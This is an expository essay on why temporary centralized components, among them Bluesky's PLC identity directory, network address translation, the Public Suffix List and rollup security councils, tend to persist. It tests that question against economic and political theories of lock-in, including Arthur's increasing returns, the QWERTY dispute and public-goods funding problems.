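# When temporary centralized defaults in AI infrastructure become permanent

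## What counts as a temporary central component

Builders of networks and software often launch with one trusted operator, list or committee and say they will replace it later. The social network Bluesky did this with its identity directory, a service that records each account's name, the server that holds its data and the cryptographic key that proves its posts are genuine. *Protecting Your Identity* (Gerakines, 2026) likens each record to a contact card. Bluesky introduced the directory in late 2022 and named it "Placeholder" because, as the engineer Bryan Newbold wrote in the documentation, its makers did not want it "to stick around forever in its current form". It now serves more than 40 million accounts, according to the PLC Organization, a Swiss association set up to run it independently. In September 2026 the association still described taking over the directory as its next major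 step (PLC Organization, 2026). In November, *PLC Directory and Rate-Limits* (Newbold, 2026) announced a change to let hosts update many accounts at once.

AI companies and governments have also described some of their own safeguards as stopgaps for a passing phase. What happened to older stopgaps is some evidence of what will happen to these.

### The three tests

A temporary central component is an operator, list, key or committee that users must trust, that they get by default, and that its makers said in writing they would replace or remove. "Central" is used roughly as in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2023), which defines centralization for internet engineers as a state in which one entity, or a small group, can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" some function.

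Trust depends on what the operator could do, whatever its intentions. Bluesky's directory cannot forge a change to an account, because each change is signed with a key that the directory does not control. (Bluesky does hold keys for people who sign up through its own app, but it does so as their host, and they can replace those keys.) According to *PLC Read Replicas* (Bluesky, 2026), users still rely on the directory to answer look-ups accurately, accept valid changes, and keep a truthful record of when and in what order changes arrived. If a thief alters a record with a stolen key, the owner has 72 hours to reverse the change with a higher-ranking key, so an operator that falsified the times could leave the account with the thief.

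A default is what a user or system gets without choosing. New Bluesky accounts receive an identifier from the directory unless the user arranges otherwise (Kleppmann et al., 2024, *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*). In January 2024, all but five of the network's 3,090,702 accounts used the directory, according to atprotocol.dev's *PLC for You and Me* (2024). Inertia is only part of the reason. The alternative ties an identity permanently to a web domain, which suits an organization with a well-known address but hardly anyone else.

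The written promise distinguishes a temporary component from one that is central by design. It usually mentions a successor, the arrangement meant to replace the component, and it may contain an exit condition, which is a date, event or test that is supposed to end the temporary arrangement. Bluesky's promise had a weak exit condition. The company named a likely successor, a consortium of approved operators, but gave no date. It promised to support the existing system until after any successor was running, which left it free to decide when to start work on one.

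The messaging app Signal falls just outside the definition. Its founder, Moxie Marlinspike, recalled in *Reflections* (2016) that early on he had expected to let independently run servers join the network once development slowed, but he had given up the idea by the time he wrote this. Because he disclosed the expectation after abandoning it, users could not have relied on it as a promise, and nobody can date or check it.

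### Some technical terms

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share. They add entries in batches, called blocks, under rules that let them agree on the contents without a manager. Validators check proposed entries and sign the ones they accept. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, validators must put up money as a stake, which makes it expensive for one party to pose as thousands of validators.

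A rollup is a network that takes load off Ethereum by processing transactions elsewhere and posting the data and results back to it, so Ethereum needs a way to reject false results. Some rollups attach a mathematical proof to each result, while others let a result stand unless somebody submits evidence that it is wrong. Both methods depend on complicated code, so many rollups have a security council, a committee whose members can jointly override or upgrade that code.

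A protocol standard is a published set of rules for exchanging messages, so that programs from different makers can work together. Adoption is voluntary. Nottingham gives the example of XMPP, a chat standard that lets users of different services talk to each other. Many of the largest services that adopted it still limited their users to talking with others on the same service. A successor can therefore be a finished standard for years while few people use it.

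The last term, certificate trust list, concerns the web. When a browser opens a secure connection, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a given key belongs to that site. The browser comes with a list of the authorities whose signatures it accepts. Few people ever look at this list, and an authority missing from it cannot vouch for a site to that browser's users.

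### Why builders start with a central part

The most defensible reason for a temporary central component is that the software is immature. In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels* (2022), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin observed that almost every rollup launched before its technology was ready, so that users and developers could start to gather, and kept a group of keyholders who could force the right result if the code had bugs. He thought teams should remove this control only when they were ready. He also saw that they might have an incentive to talk about the fully trustless future rather than about whom users were currently trusting.

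Speed is another reason to start with a central component. In the same discussion, a developer of the rollup StarkNet explained that the team had left decentralization until last "to move fast", since functions and performance are easier to fix while one party runs everything. Marlinspike makes a broader version of this argument. He pointed out that WhatsApp brought end-to-end encryption to over a billion people with a single update, whereas email has so many independent operators that it may never get there. *An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'* replies that Marlinspike chose his examples carefully. He counts HTTP, the protocol beneath the web, among those frozen in the 1990s, yet hardly anyone cites him to argue for giving up on the web. The objection weakens his general claim, but speed still makes centralization attractive to a small team. A central service can also be very cheap.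 In early 2024, Bluesky's directory served over five million accounts from a few small servers and a database costing $670 a month.

Moving quickly also has drawbacks. After thieves emptied its blockchain bridge in 2022, the game company Sky Mavis admitted that it had made trade-offs "while racing for mainstream adoption" (Blockworks, *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security*).

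Someone must also be able to repair faults. A reader of Buterin's proposal asked what would happen if an attacker found a flaw that could drain a rollup within days, but the rules delayed any upgrade by weeks. The reply in the thread was that users would have to bear that risk, because a group that can fix broken code quickly can also abuse that power.

Some of these reasons are more likely to go away than others. Code can become reliable, and people can test whether it has. The pressure to move fast may never ease, as Marlinspike concluded about his own industry. The need for repairs shrinks as software matures but probably never reaches zero. A promise to remove a component "when things settle down" is therefore much less credible than a promise to remove it once the code has passed a stated test.

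### Six outcomes

Suppose that a company launches a chat network with a single address-book server, which every app consults to find other users, and writes that the server is temporary. Six things can then happen:

- Removed: the company switches the server off, and the apps find one another without it.
- Replaced on paper but still used: a shared address book opens, but the apps still come set to the old server and most look-ups go there.
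- Handed to a new operator: a foundation takes over the server, and every app depends on it as before.
- Redescribed as permanent: the company deletes the word "temporary" from its documentation and presents the server as a core service.
- Kept unchanged: ten years on, the server is running and the documentation still calls it temporary.
- Lapsed with no successor: the company shuts the server down, nothing takes its place, and users can no longer find one another.

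Handing a central component to a new operator does not remove it, although the two are easily confused. Under Nottingham's definition, an organization with good governance is "still a centralizing entity". The new operator may well be more accountable than the old one, but users still have to trust it.

One component can also meet several of these fates, at different times or in different parts. In a documentation change headed "re-frame away from 'placeholder' story", Bluesky removed the explanation of the old name and said that PLC stood for "Public Ledger of Credentials". The company now offers the system to other applications as a persistent identifier, and its *DID PLC Directory* promises that existing identifiers will keep working. Bluesky has thus redescribed the identifiers as permanent, but not the directory that serves them. *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials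 (PLC) Directory Organization* (2025) announced that the directory would be handed over to a new body, and said the company expected neither that body nor a single global directory to be final. A judgment about such a case should therefore state its date and which part it covers.

### Persistence and harm

Whether a component outlived its promised end is a separate question from whether anyone was worse off because it did, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

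Persistence did do harm on Ronin, the blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Ronin had nine validators, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) traces the problem to November 2021, when heavy traffic led Sky Mavis to ask the Axie DAO, an organization that ran one of the other validators, for permission to sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 an attacker broke into Sky Mavis's systems, gained control of the company's own four validators and used the leftover permission to get the fifth signature. The attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-linked coin USDC, a loss of $625 million according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers 'Made Some Trade-offs' That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators,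 so the leftover permission is only part of the explanation. The permission had done no visible damage for some three months before the attack, which shows that a lack of visible damage is weak evidence that a leftover power is safe.

Keeping a central component can also protect people. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, used a deliberately simple model to work this out for security councils. Each council member has an independent 10 percent chance of being "broken", which means signing wrong results and failing to sign right ones. The rollup's code fails with probability p.

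If a council of seven has full control by majority vote, the rollup fails when four members are broken, a chance of 0.27 percent whatever the quality of the code. Suppose instead that the code decides and six of eight members can override it. The rollup then fails if the code fails while at least three members are broken, since too few remain to correct it, or if six are broken and can impose a false result themselves. That comes to about 0.0381p + 0.0000234. With no council, the chance of failure is simply p. Putting three values of p into these formulas gives the following chances that the rollup fails:

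| Chance that the code fails | Council in full control | Six of eight can override | No council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

The better option differs in each row. If the code has a 1 percent chance of failing, abolishing the override would make users about 25 times more likely to experience a failure. On these assumptions, abolishing it lowers their risk only if the chance of a code failure is below roughly 1 in 41,000.

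The weak point is the assumption that council members are independent. They can collude or fall to the same attack. At Ronin, one break-in yielded five of nine signatures. Buterin acknowledges that members can fail together, and takes this as a reason to rely on councils less than the figures suggest. He thinks full control by a council is almost never justified, even at launch, but he also calls it a mistake to remove the override too quickly. L2BEAT's *Stages Framework*, a public rating of rollups, warns that its ratings measure decentralization and that a team can easily deploy a fully decentralized rollup that is very unsafe.

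Outside blockchains, there is seldom a formula to apply. Nottingham considers some central functions unavoidable, such as the single root that keeps internet names consistent worldwide. He worries most about functions that are not broadly accepted as necessary or beneficial, are not accountable to anyone, entrench a favoured party, or threaten the features that made the internet successful. He does not list how long a component has lasted, although time may well help entrench a favoured party.

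By these standards, Bluesky's directory has clearly persisted, but it is so far doubtful that it has caused harm. Bluesky's *Looking Back At 2024 AT Protocol Development* reported that the system had been "operating reliably" and, in the same sentence, that the directory needed to be decentralized. The claim of reliability is Bluesky's judgement of its own service, but outsiders now have a better way to check it. In February 2026 Bluesky released software that lets anyone keep a full copy of the directory and verify each change as it arrives. If the operator deleted a change, the copies would preserve the evidence, though they would not catch every kind of misconduct. Users still depend on the same central directory, but its operator can do less to them unnoticed.

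## Theories of why temporary arrangements persist

Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why people keep an arrangement after the reason for it has gone. Some focus on its users, some on the people who would have to pay for a replacement, and some on its operator. Each can explain why a stopgap lasts, so a single long-lived stopgap is weak evidence for any of them. However, they lead to different predictions about which stopgaps will last.

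### Increasing returns

Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models markets in which each technology improves as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns. Makers fix the technology's faults, more people learn to use it, and more accessories fit it. Customers in the model arrive one at a time, choose whichever of two technologies benefits them more at that moment, and keep it.

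Liebowitz and Margolis, critics of Brian Arthur, use one of his numerical examples in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The first ten people to choose technology A each get a payoff of 10, the next ten get 11, and so on. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten users.

| Customers | Payoff to each if all choose A | Payoff to each if all choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 10 | 4 |
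| 31st to 40th | 13 | 13 |
| 91st to 100th | 19 | 31 |
| Total for 100 customers | 1,450 | 1,750 |

The first customer chooses A because it pays 10 and B pays only 4. That choice makes A slightly better for later customers, so they choose it too, and B never gets its first user. After a hundred customers, they have together earned 300 less than they could have, even though each chose the better option available at the time. The subsidy needed to persuade a customer to choose B also rises, from just over 6 for the first customer to more than 16 for the 101st, because A now pays 20 and B still pays 4.

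In that example A always wins, but chance can decide the outcome when customers have different tastes. Suppose half of them prefer A, which is initially worth 10 to them against 5 for B, and the other half prefer B, which is initially worth 12 to them against 3 for A. Each technology's value to every customer rises by 2 for each earlier user of it. Customers arrive in random order and at first follow their own taste. Once A is five users ahead, its lead adds 10 points, which outweighs the 9-point preference of B's natural customers, and everybody picks A from then on. If B gets three users ahead first, everybody picks B. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead either way, so A wins three times in eight. With equal numbers of users, B would be worth 2 more than A to the average customer, so in those cases the order of the early arrivals leaves the market permanently with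 the worse technology.

In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur set out the assumptions this result depends on: customers cannot wait, nobody owns either technology, and nobody chooses with later customers in mind. He also found that if the benefits of growth level off, the two technologies may end up sharing the market.

A stopgap seldom has to compete for adoption like this, because it is usually the only option at the start. Arthur thought that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology for sound reasons, and by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. None of his formal models described this case. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. The makers of a temporary component deliberately give it this kind of lead, and its successor starts with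 no users.

Expectations can widen the leader's advantage. *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2023) examines digital payments, which become more useful to each user as others join, and finds that the same market can settle in more than one way. A successor could therefore fail mainly because people expect it to. Arthur advised policymakers that a small subsidy will not revive an option that has fallen behind, while a large one may drive out the leader. Modest support for a successor may therefore be wasted.

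This account would be doubtful if users steadily moved to a successor that was still small, unsubsidized and only slightly better than the stopgap, or if stopgaps with a handful of dependants lasted as long as those with millions.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Nobody declared it a stopgap, but it outlived the problem it was meant to fix. In the economic historian Paul David's account, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop the type bars from jamming. By the mid-1890s, other mechanisms had removed that problem. Some rival machines had a more sensible layout, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, their makers began to offer QWERTY as well.

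David named three conditions that produced this. Typewriters and typists had to match, so the value of each depended on the other. As more people used one layout, hiring, training and buying for it became cheaper for everyone. And touch typists could not easily unlearn the layout they knew. By then manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

Paul David also believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard layout, QWERTY. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, would pay for itself within ten days of their return to work. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior.

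*Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason, retells for a general audience earlier findings about a Navy study of Dvorak's keyboard layout. The Navy retrained 14 typists on the layout, and their speed rose by 75 percent. A second group of 18 received more training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on the layout and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

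Strong ran his own trial for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's layout. When they trained further alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, the QWERTY group improved faster. This is good evidence that an office of the time was right not to switch, but weaker evidence about people who learn Dvorak's layout from the start, since the trial retrained typists who already used QWERTY.

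Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested stories about the layout's origins with probability theory and simple search experiments, and strongly supported David's side. Those tests concern how the layout arose more than how fast people type with it. On the other side, Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. But a laboratory market probably has no equivalent of ten years' typing practice. If the two keyboards are about equally good, QWERTY still illustrates how an early lead can decide a standard, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost much as a result. David himself warned that his story did not establish how much of the world works this way.

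Liebowitz and Margolis think people confuse three claims about how history affects choices. The first is that past events may determine which of two equally good options wins, leaving no one worse off. The second is that people may regret a choice they could not have known to avoid. The third is that people may stay with an inferior option even though somebody knows of a better one and a feasible way to reach it. Liebowitz and Margolis call only this third kind of error "remediable", and they think it is rare because whoever fixes it can make money. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 4, an owner of technology B could pay early customers to join and recover the money from later ones. Over a hundred customers, B generates 1,750 and A only 1,450, so B's owner can afford to bid more.

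They also point to video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS recorded for longer, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Betamax's head start did not protect it from a rival with an advantage customers cared about.

This reply is less reassuring about temporary components. A builder who promises in writing to replace a component already knows about the problem, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the delay, although the builder may have underestimated the cost. The replacement is also often an open protocol that nobody owns, so there is no owner to subsidize the switch and recover the money from later users. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998), a survey of the field, limits its negative verdict to private markets and says that outside them "less is known". Its view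 would be weaker if there were many documented cases in which people stayed for years with an option they knew was worse, even though they would have gained more than they lost by moving.

### Institutions

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that increasing returns are stronger in politics than in markets because committees and official procedures rarely compete for customers. Political action usually works only if many others join in. People who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour. It is often hard to tell whether a policy is working, so mistakes can last. A politician who reforms an institution may suffer politically years before anybody sees the benefit. Designers also make some rules difficult to change in order to bind their successors.

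Organizations develop habits, just as typists do. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared organizations' internal channels and codes to durable capital assets. Suppose an interim committee approves changes to a network. After three years, contracts name the committee, applicants know what it expects, and engineers know whom to call when something breaks. A successor with better rules would have to build all of this again.

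Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on Pierson and expects early technical and governance choices in AI to leave lasting traces in later models. The support for this is mostly historical analogy, and one of the analogies also suggests the opposite. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a contest between incompatible railway gauges by political decision, which suggests that authority can end an arrangement as well as entrench one, even before users switch voluntarily.

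If Pierson is right, an interim body should become harder to abolish each year. It would count against him if governments and companies closed ten-year-old interim bodies as readily as one-year-old ones. Finding that they close older bodies less often would not prove him right, because people may close the useless bodies first. The remaining bodies would then tend to be old, useful and unlikely to be closed, even if age itself gave them no protection.

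### Drift

An arrangement's effects can also change while its wording stays the same, which the political scientist Jacob Hacker called drift. He studied American social policy, where the main public programmes survived repeated attempts to cut them but covered less of the risk families faced as jobs became less secure and employers withdrew benefits. Opponents of a larger welfare state only had to block updates to these programmes, not repeal them.

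A temporary component can drift when the system around it grows, even if the component itself stays the same. Suppose any five keyholders can together open a vault holding a network's money, and bribing or hacking each of them costs a thief $1 million. While the vault holds $2 million, a thief who robbed it would lose $3 million. Three years later it holds $600 million. The five-keyholder rule may have been adequate for a trial, but an attack would now be very profitable.

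Drift explains why a temporary rule becomes more harmful better than it explains why the rule survives. Something else, such as a veto or inattention, has to stop people from updating the rule. Drift also differs from the gradual erosion of safety margins, in which people relax a rule in practice. To check for drift, one would compare a rule with its circumstances over time. If operators regularly add keyholders or cap deposits as a vault fills up, drift is not occurring. Drift cannot explain a rule that did as much harm on its first day as it does now.

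### Who pays for the successor

Users cannot move off a temporary arrangement until someone finishes its replacement. The replacement is often a public good, meaning that everyone can use it whether or not they paid for it. This problem gets worse when the temporary arrangement works well.

Suppose ten companies share an address-book server that one of them built cheaply as a stopgap. A reliable address book is worth $4 million to each company, and the server already provides $3.5 million of that. A decentralized successor would cost $3 million to finish and would add the remaining $500,000 for each company, mainly by removing the risk that the server's operator fails or cheats.

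| Situation | One company pays the whole cost | All ten share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| No stopgap exists | Gains $4 million, pays $3 million: $1 million ahead | Gain $40 million, pay $3 million: $37 million ahead |
| The stopgap works | Gains $0.5 million, pays $3 million: $2.5 million behind | Gain $5 million, pay $3 million: $2 million ahead |

Any one of the companies would build the successor for its own use if the stopgap didn't exist. Because the stopgap is available, no single company will pay for the successor, even though it is still worth more to the group than it costs. The companies could split the bill at $300,000 each, and each would come out $200,000 ahead. However, a company that expects the others to pay anyway does better by contributing nothing. Seven companies could cover the whole cost and still profit, so each has reason to hope to be among the three that get the successor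 free.

Raising $3 million is a different problem from getting users to switch. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes how each person can do best by staying with an old technology while everyone else stays, even though all of them would gain by moving together. A credible switchover date may be enough to solve that problem, because each user wants to go where the others are going, but it would not raise the money.

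Companies can fund a successor to a temporary system through pledges that bind them only if the total reaches the target, so that none of them pays for one that is never finished. A very large user may also gain enough from the successor to pay for it alone, even though others would benefit too. Someone must still pay for upkeep after that. This problem also affects the unpaid operators of Ethereum's relays, the trusted intermediaries that pass blocks to validators.

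On this account, successors should stall when their benefits are spread thinly and get finished when one party gains more than the whole cost. If a fully funded successor still stalled for years, there would have to be another explanation, perhaps that the engineering was harder than anyone expected. The account also wouldn't explain why a dominant user refused to pay when it stood to gain more than the cost.

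### What the operator stands to lose

Now suppose the operator of the stopgap has a financial interest in keeping it. An outside firm runs the address-book server and charges each of the ten companies $40,000 a year. If the companies moved to the successor, the firm would lose $2 million in fees over five years. Each company would save $200,000, which raises its gain from switching to $700,000, still far short of the $3 million cost. The firm has more at stake than any two of its customers combined, so it will probably attend every meeting about the successor and may try to delay the move by asking for more tests.

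Control can matter as much as fees. An operator may decide who gets listed, see who is looking up whom, or set the technical rules that other companies must follow. It often also decides when work on a successor begins, as Bluesky does, and may judge whether the result is ready. Even an honest operator may be slow to hand over control, because it knows the successor's faults in detail, will be blamed if the changeover goes wrong, and bears little of the harm from delay.

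Some operators would gladly give up the role because it brings bills, complaints and legal risk. Others want to replace the component because they will own its successor. Customers left the operating system DOS for Windows, as Reason points out, and Microsoft sold both. Ownership can speed up a replacement, much as Liebowitz and Margolis argue, provided that the owner keeps its position afterward.

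If operator incentives explain much of why stopgaps persist, operators who get money and influence from a stopgap should keep it longer than those who get neither. A more demanding test is whether operators are quicker to deliver a successor they will control than one that makes them unnecessary.

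## Case histories from internet protocols

To choose between these explanations, it helps to know what a stopgap's builders intended, who was responsible for replacing it, and where that work stopped. Public records of this exist for three internet projects: a way for many computers to share one address, a list of the boundaries between websites, and Bluesky's identity directory.

### Network address translation

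Every packet of data on the internet carries the numerical addresses of its sender and recipient. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and by the early 1990s engineers expected to run out. Egevang and Francis (1994) suggested a way to limit demand in *The IP Network Address Translator (NAT)*, published as RFC 1631, one of the numbered memos in which internet engineers set out their designs. They called their method a "short-term solution", to be used until protocols with longer addresses were ready, and didn't give a date for that.

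They reasoned that few computers in a company's network talk to the outside at any one time. Many companies can therefore use the same private addresses internally, as long as a translator at the edge of each network swaps private addresses for public ones when necessary. In their example, a computer at one company, with the private address 10.33.96.5, contacts a computer at another:

1. The first computer sends a packet to 198.76.28.4, a public address that stands for the recipient.
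2. The sender's translator replaces 10.33.96.5 with a public address, 198.76.29.7, and passes the packet to the internet.
3. The recipient's translator replaces 198.76.28.4 with the recipient's private address, 10.81.13.22.
4. Replies travel back the same way, with the swaps reversed.

Neither computer needs new software, and a third company can give 10.33.96.5 to one of its own machines without causing confusion. Later translators also rewrite port numbers, which computers use to tell their connections apart, so several machines can use one public address at once. *IP Addresses through 2025* (Huston, 2026) reports that more than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion public addresses, or roughly ten devices per address.

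Egevang and Francis acknowledged that address translation breaks programs that put addresses inside their messages, rules out some kinds of encryption, and makes it harder to find the machine responsible for abuse. They thought these flaws made it "inappropriate as a long term solution", and perhaps as a short-term one too.

Network address translation is less centralized than Bluesky's directory, because each network runs its own translator and nobody controls them all. The case is therefore better evidence about temporary components than about central ones.

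The successor, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses, enough to give every device its own. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes internet standards, ratified it in 1998. But the IETF could only publish the design, and network operators, equipment makers and website owners each had to deploy it at their own expense.

Companies had little reason to hurry to install IPv6. IPv4 and IPv6 computers cannot communicate directly, and early attempts to design a compatible protocol failed, according to *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) from APNIC, which hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. A company that installed IPv6 in 2000 still needed IPv4 to reach almost everybody, so it still had to cope with the address shortage. Installing a translator saved addresses immediately and didn't require other companies to do anything. That year, a reviewer for the Network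 Working Group found that translators were becoming widespread "in spite of the prediction". Srisuresh and Egevang's *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (2001) restated the trade-off: networks lose direct connections between machines, but nobody has to change a computer or a router.

During the 1990s, Huston explains, the internet moved from computers contacting one another as equals to customers' devices contacting servers. Translators handle this well because the customer's device always opens the connection. Programs that could not work behind a translator fell out of use. This is close to how Arthur thought lock-in usually happens. The harm is hard to measure because nobody can count the programs that developers never wrote.

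IPv6 has nevertheless made a lot of progress. The share of Google's users who connect to it over IPv6 touched 50.1 percent on 28 March 2026, up from less than 5 percent before 2014, according to Network World's *IPv6 may briefly have accounted for more than half of internet traffic* (2026). APNIC's estimate in April was 42 percent. APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users, which probably explains most of the difference. Google's share has risen by just under four percentage points a year since 2014. If that pace continued, which is far from certain, IPv6 would reach everyone in about 2039, about 41 years after the IETF ratified it.

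Access to IPv6 also doesn't guarantee its use. In China, 77 percent of internet users had IPv6 in December 2025, but it carried only 35 percent of the country's traffic in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026).

Adding IPv6 also does not remove the need for translators. In August 2026, 54 percent of 5.3 million website hosts supported both protocols, and the other 2.4 million supported only IPv4, according to CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*. A device with only an IPv6 address needs an intermediary to reach the IPv4-only sites.

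CircleID attributes much of the recent growth to large hosting companies, which can give customers IPv6 without the customers having to choose it. Defaults can thus help a successor spread, as well as keep a stopgap in place, once a few big firms change them. APNIC adds that newer networks, such as India's Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to start with IPv6, while older ones wanted full value from the IPv4 equipment they already owned. Both observations support the idea that switching costs kept IPv4 in use, but they count against a strong version of lock-in, in which the successor never gains significant adoption.

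Huston still finds no "common sense of urgency" about IPv6. Networks transferred 33 million IPv4 addresses to one another in 2025, through sales and mergers, so a company that runs short can often buy more. He doubts that translators can absorb growth forever, and expects the internet to fragment rather than finish moving to IPv6. APNIC rejects the idea that slow adoption is a failure, because each operator had sensible reasons for its timing. Even if each delay was sensible, together they can hold up the transition for decades.

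### The Public Suffix List

A browser has to determine which web addresses belong to the same owner. One company probably controls mail.example.com and shop.example.com, so they can safely share cookies, the small files that sites use to remember visitors. But alice.co.uk and bob.co.uk may have different owners. If Alice's site could set a cookie for everything under co.uk, the browser would also send it to Bob's site.

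The domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses, has no way to mark where one owner's names end and another's begin. Volunteers maintain the Public Suffix List, a file of endings such as .com and .co.uk under which unrelated people can register names. A browser finds the listed ending and treats the name immediately to its left as the owner's. Everyone who uses the browser depends on the file, though hardly any of them chose it.

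The list only partly fits the definition of a temporary central component, because the plan to replace it came from the IETF rather than from its makers. In *DBOUND interest @ IETF 114?* (2022), a participant in the IETF's later discussions recalled that the makers "saw and solved a problem" without seeking consensus first.

Discussion of a replacement began in 2014, and the following year the IETF set up a working group called DBOUND ("domain boundaries"). In the group's charter, published in *Concluded WG Domain Boundaries (dbound)*, the IETF asked for a single solution if possible and hoped to cover everything people were using the list for. Some programs have one domain name and need to find the organization at the top of it, while others have two and need to know whether the same organization controls both. The group could create new types of record in the domain name system, but it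 could not change the system itself or the web and email standards that would use the answer.

The IETF's volunteers were to write the standard, which the makers of browsers and email software would then have to adopt. In May 2016 Kucherawy (2016), in *DBOUND and paths forward*, reported on behalf of the group's two chairs that the group was stuck. Browser makers had not offered to help or to adopt the result, and had not even agreed that there was "a serious problem that needs to be solved". The email community was much keener. It used the list in DMARC, a standard for detecting forged senders, and worried that poor upkeep would affect its service. The chairs proposed to drop the web problem and solve only the email problem.

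Eleven months later, the IETF closed the group. The reason given in the IETF's *WG Action* (2017) was that the group had failed to agree on any specific proposal. According to *Domain Boundaries (DBOUND)* (Woolf, Pearce and Wicinski, 2023), the members had not even agreed on a statement of the problem.

The browser makers' attitude is consistent with a working stopgap reducing demand for its successor. They already had a free list that did the job, and they had a safe way to handle gaps in it. According to IETF minutes (2014), Gervase Markham, who presented the list's uses, explained that browsers treat an unknown top-level ending as a boundary. But their lack of interest cannot fully explain the group's failure, because the email community wanted a solution for email alone, which would not have needed the browser makers. Disagreement about what to build was probably at least as important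 as the lack of demand.

The idea has come back more than once. *resuscitating dbound (2022)* began with a participant whose colleagues had been discussing the Public Suffix List's "scaling limits". In February 2023, Woolf and two colleagues requested a new meeting, citing recent interest and developments in DMARC. Participants met to consider a new group but decided they were not ready to form one. They asked that any future charter explain how its solution would relate to the list, which volunteers still maintain.

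### Bluesky's identity directory

Of the three cases, Bluesky's directory comes closest to the definition of a temporary central component. It has a single operator, and its makers wrote that they hoped to replace it or make it less centralized, but they did not commit to doing so.

Suppose an app needs to show a post by Tim Burks, a software developer. His handle, timburks.me, could change, so the app uses his permanent identifier, which consists of "did:plc:" and 24 letters and digits. Looking up the current details behind such an identifier is known as resolving it:

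1. The app sends the identifier to plc.directory.
2. The directory returns a short document containing his handle, the address of the server that holds his posts, and the public key that goes with them.
3. The app fetches the post from that server and uses the key to check the signature.
4. The app should also confirm that timburks.me points back to the same identifier. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) warns that the directory does not check whether people own the names they claim.

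The identifier is a hash of the account's first record, so anyone can recompute it. Burks recomputed his own and got a match, as he describes in *Risks of DID:PLC* (timburks.me, 2026). Apps still need a trustworthy record of when each change was accepted, so he suggests that several directories could issue signed receipts for the changes they accept, and that apps could choose whose receipts to trust. Burks says he is not a security expert, and nobody has shown that his scheme would work at scale, but it suggests that a successor need not be very elaborate.

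Bluesky's plans for a successor have become less definite over time. The plans appear in the README, an introductory file in the project's public code repository. Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold (username bnewbold) edited the file in two changes, *more README tweaks* and *re-frame away from "placeholder" story*, which both show the old and new wording side by side.

| Version of the README | What PLC stands for | Bluesky's stated plan |
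|---|---|---|
| Before the first edit | Placeholder | It does not want the system "to stick around in its current form", and hopes to replace it or evolve it into something less centralized |
| After the first edit | Placeholder | The same, except that the system should not stick around "forever" |
| Before the second edit | "Originally" placeholder | The same hope, with a promise to support the current form until after any successor is running |
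| After the second edit | Public Ledger of Credentials | It expects to evolve the system into something less centralized, in a way that keeps old identifiers working |

The second edit removed the hope of replacing the system but kept the goal of making it less centralized. The directory's home page changed more. Its August 2024 text mentioned the possibility that a successor might one day replace the method. In the new text, which gives figures for October 2024, Bluesky wrote only that the system might evolve "to add functionality or improve security".

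When Bluesky announced its plan for an independent operator in September 2025, Mora (2025), who works on identity standards, told colleagues that "maybe" PLC no longer meant "placeholder."

Bluesky had good reason to stop talking about replacement as it grew. According to the new text, over 12 million identifiers had been registered, twice the figure on the page it replaced, and other programs had come to rely on them. Even small early choices had become difficult to undo. The first accounts used an older record format, which the engineers still have to support because the accounts' identifiers are hashes of those records. According to the specification, these identifiers "will unfortunately be around forever".

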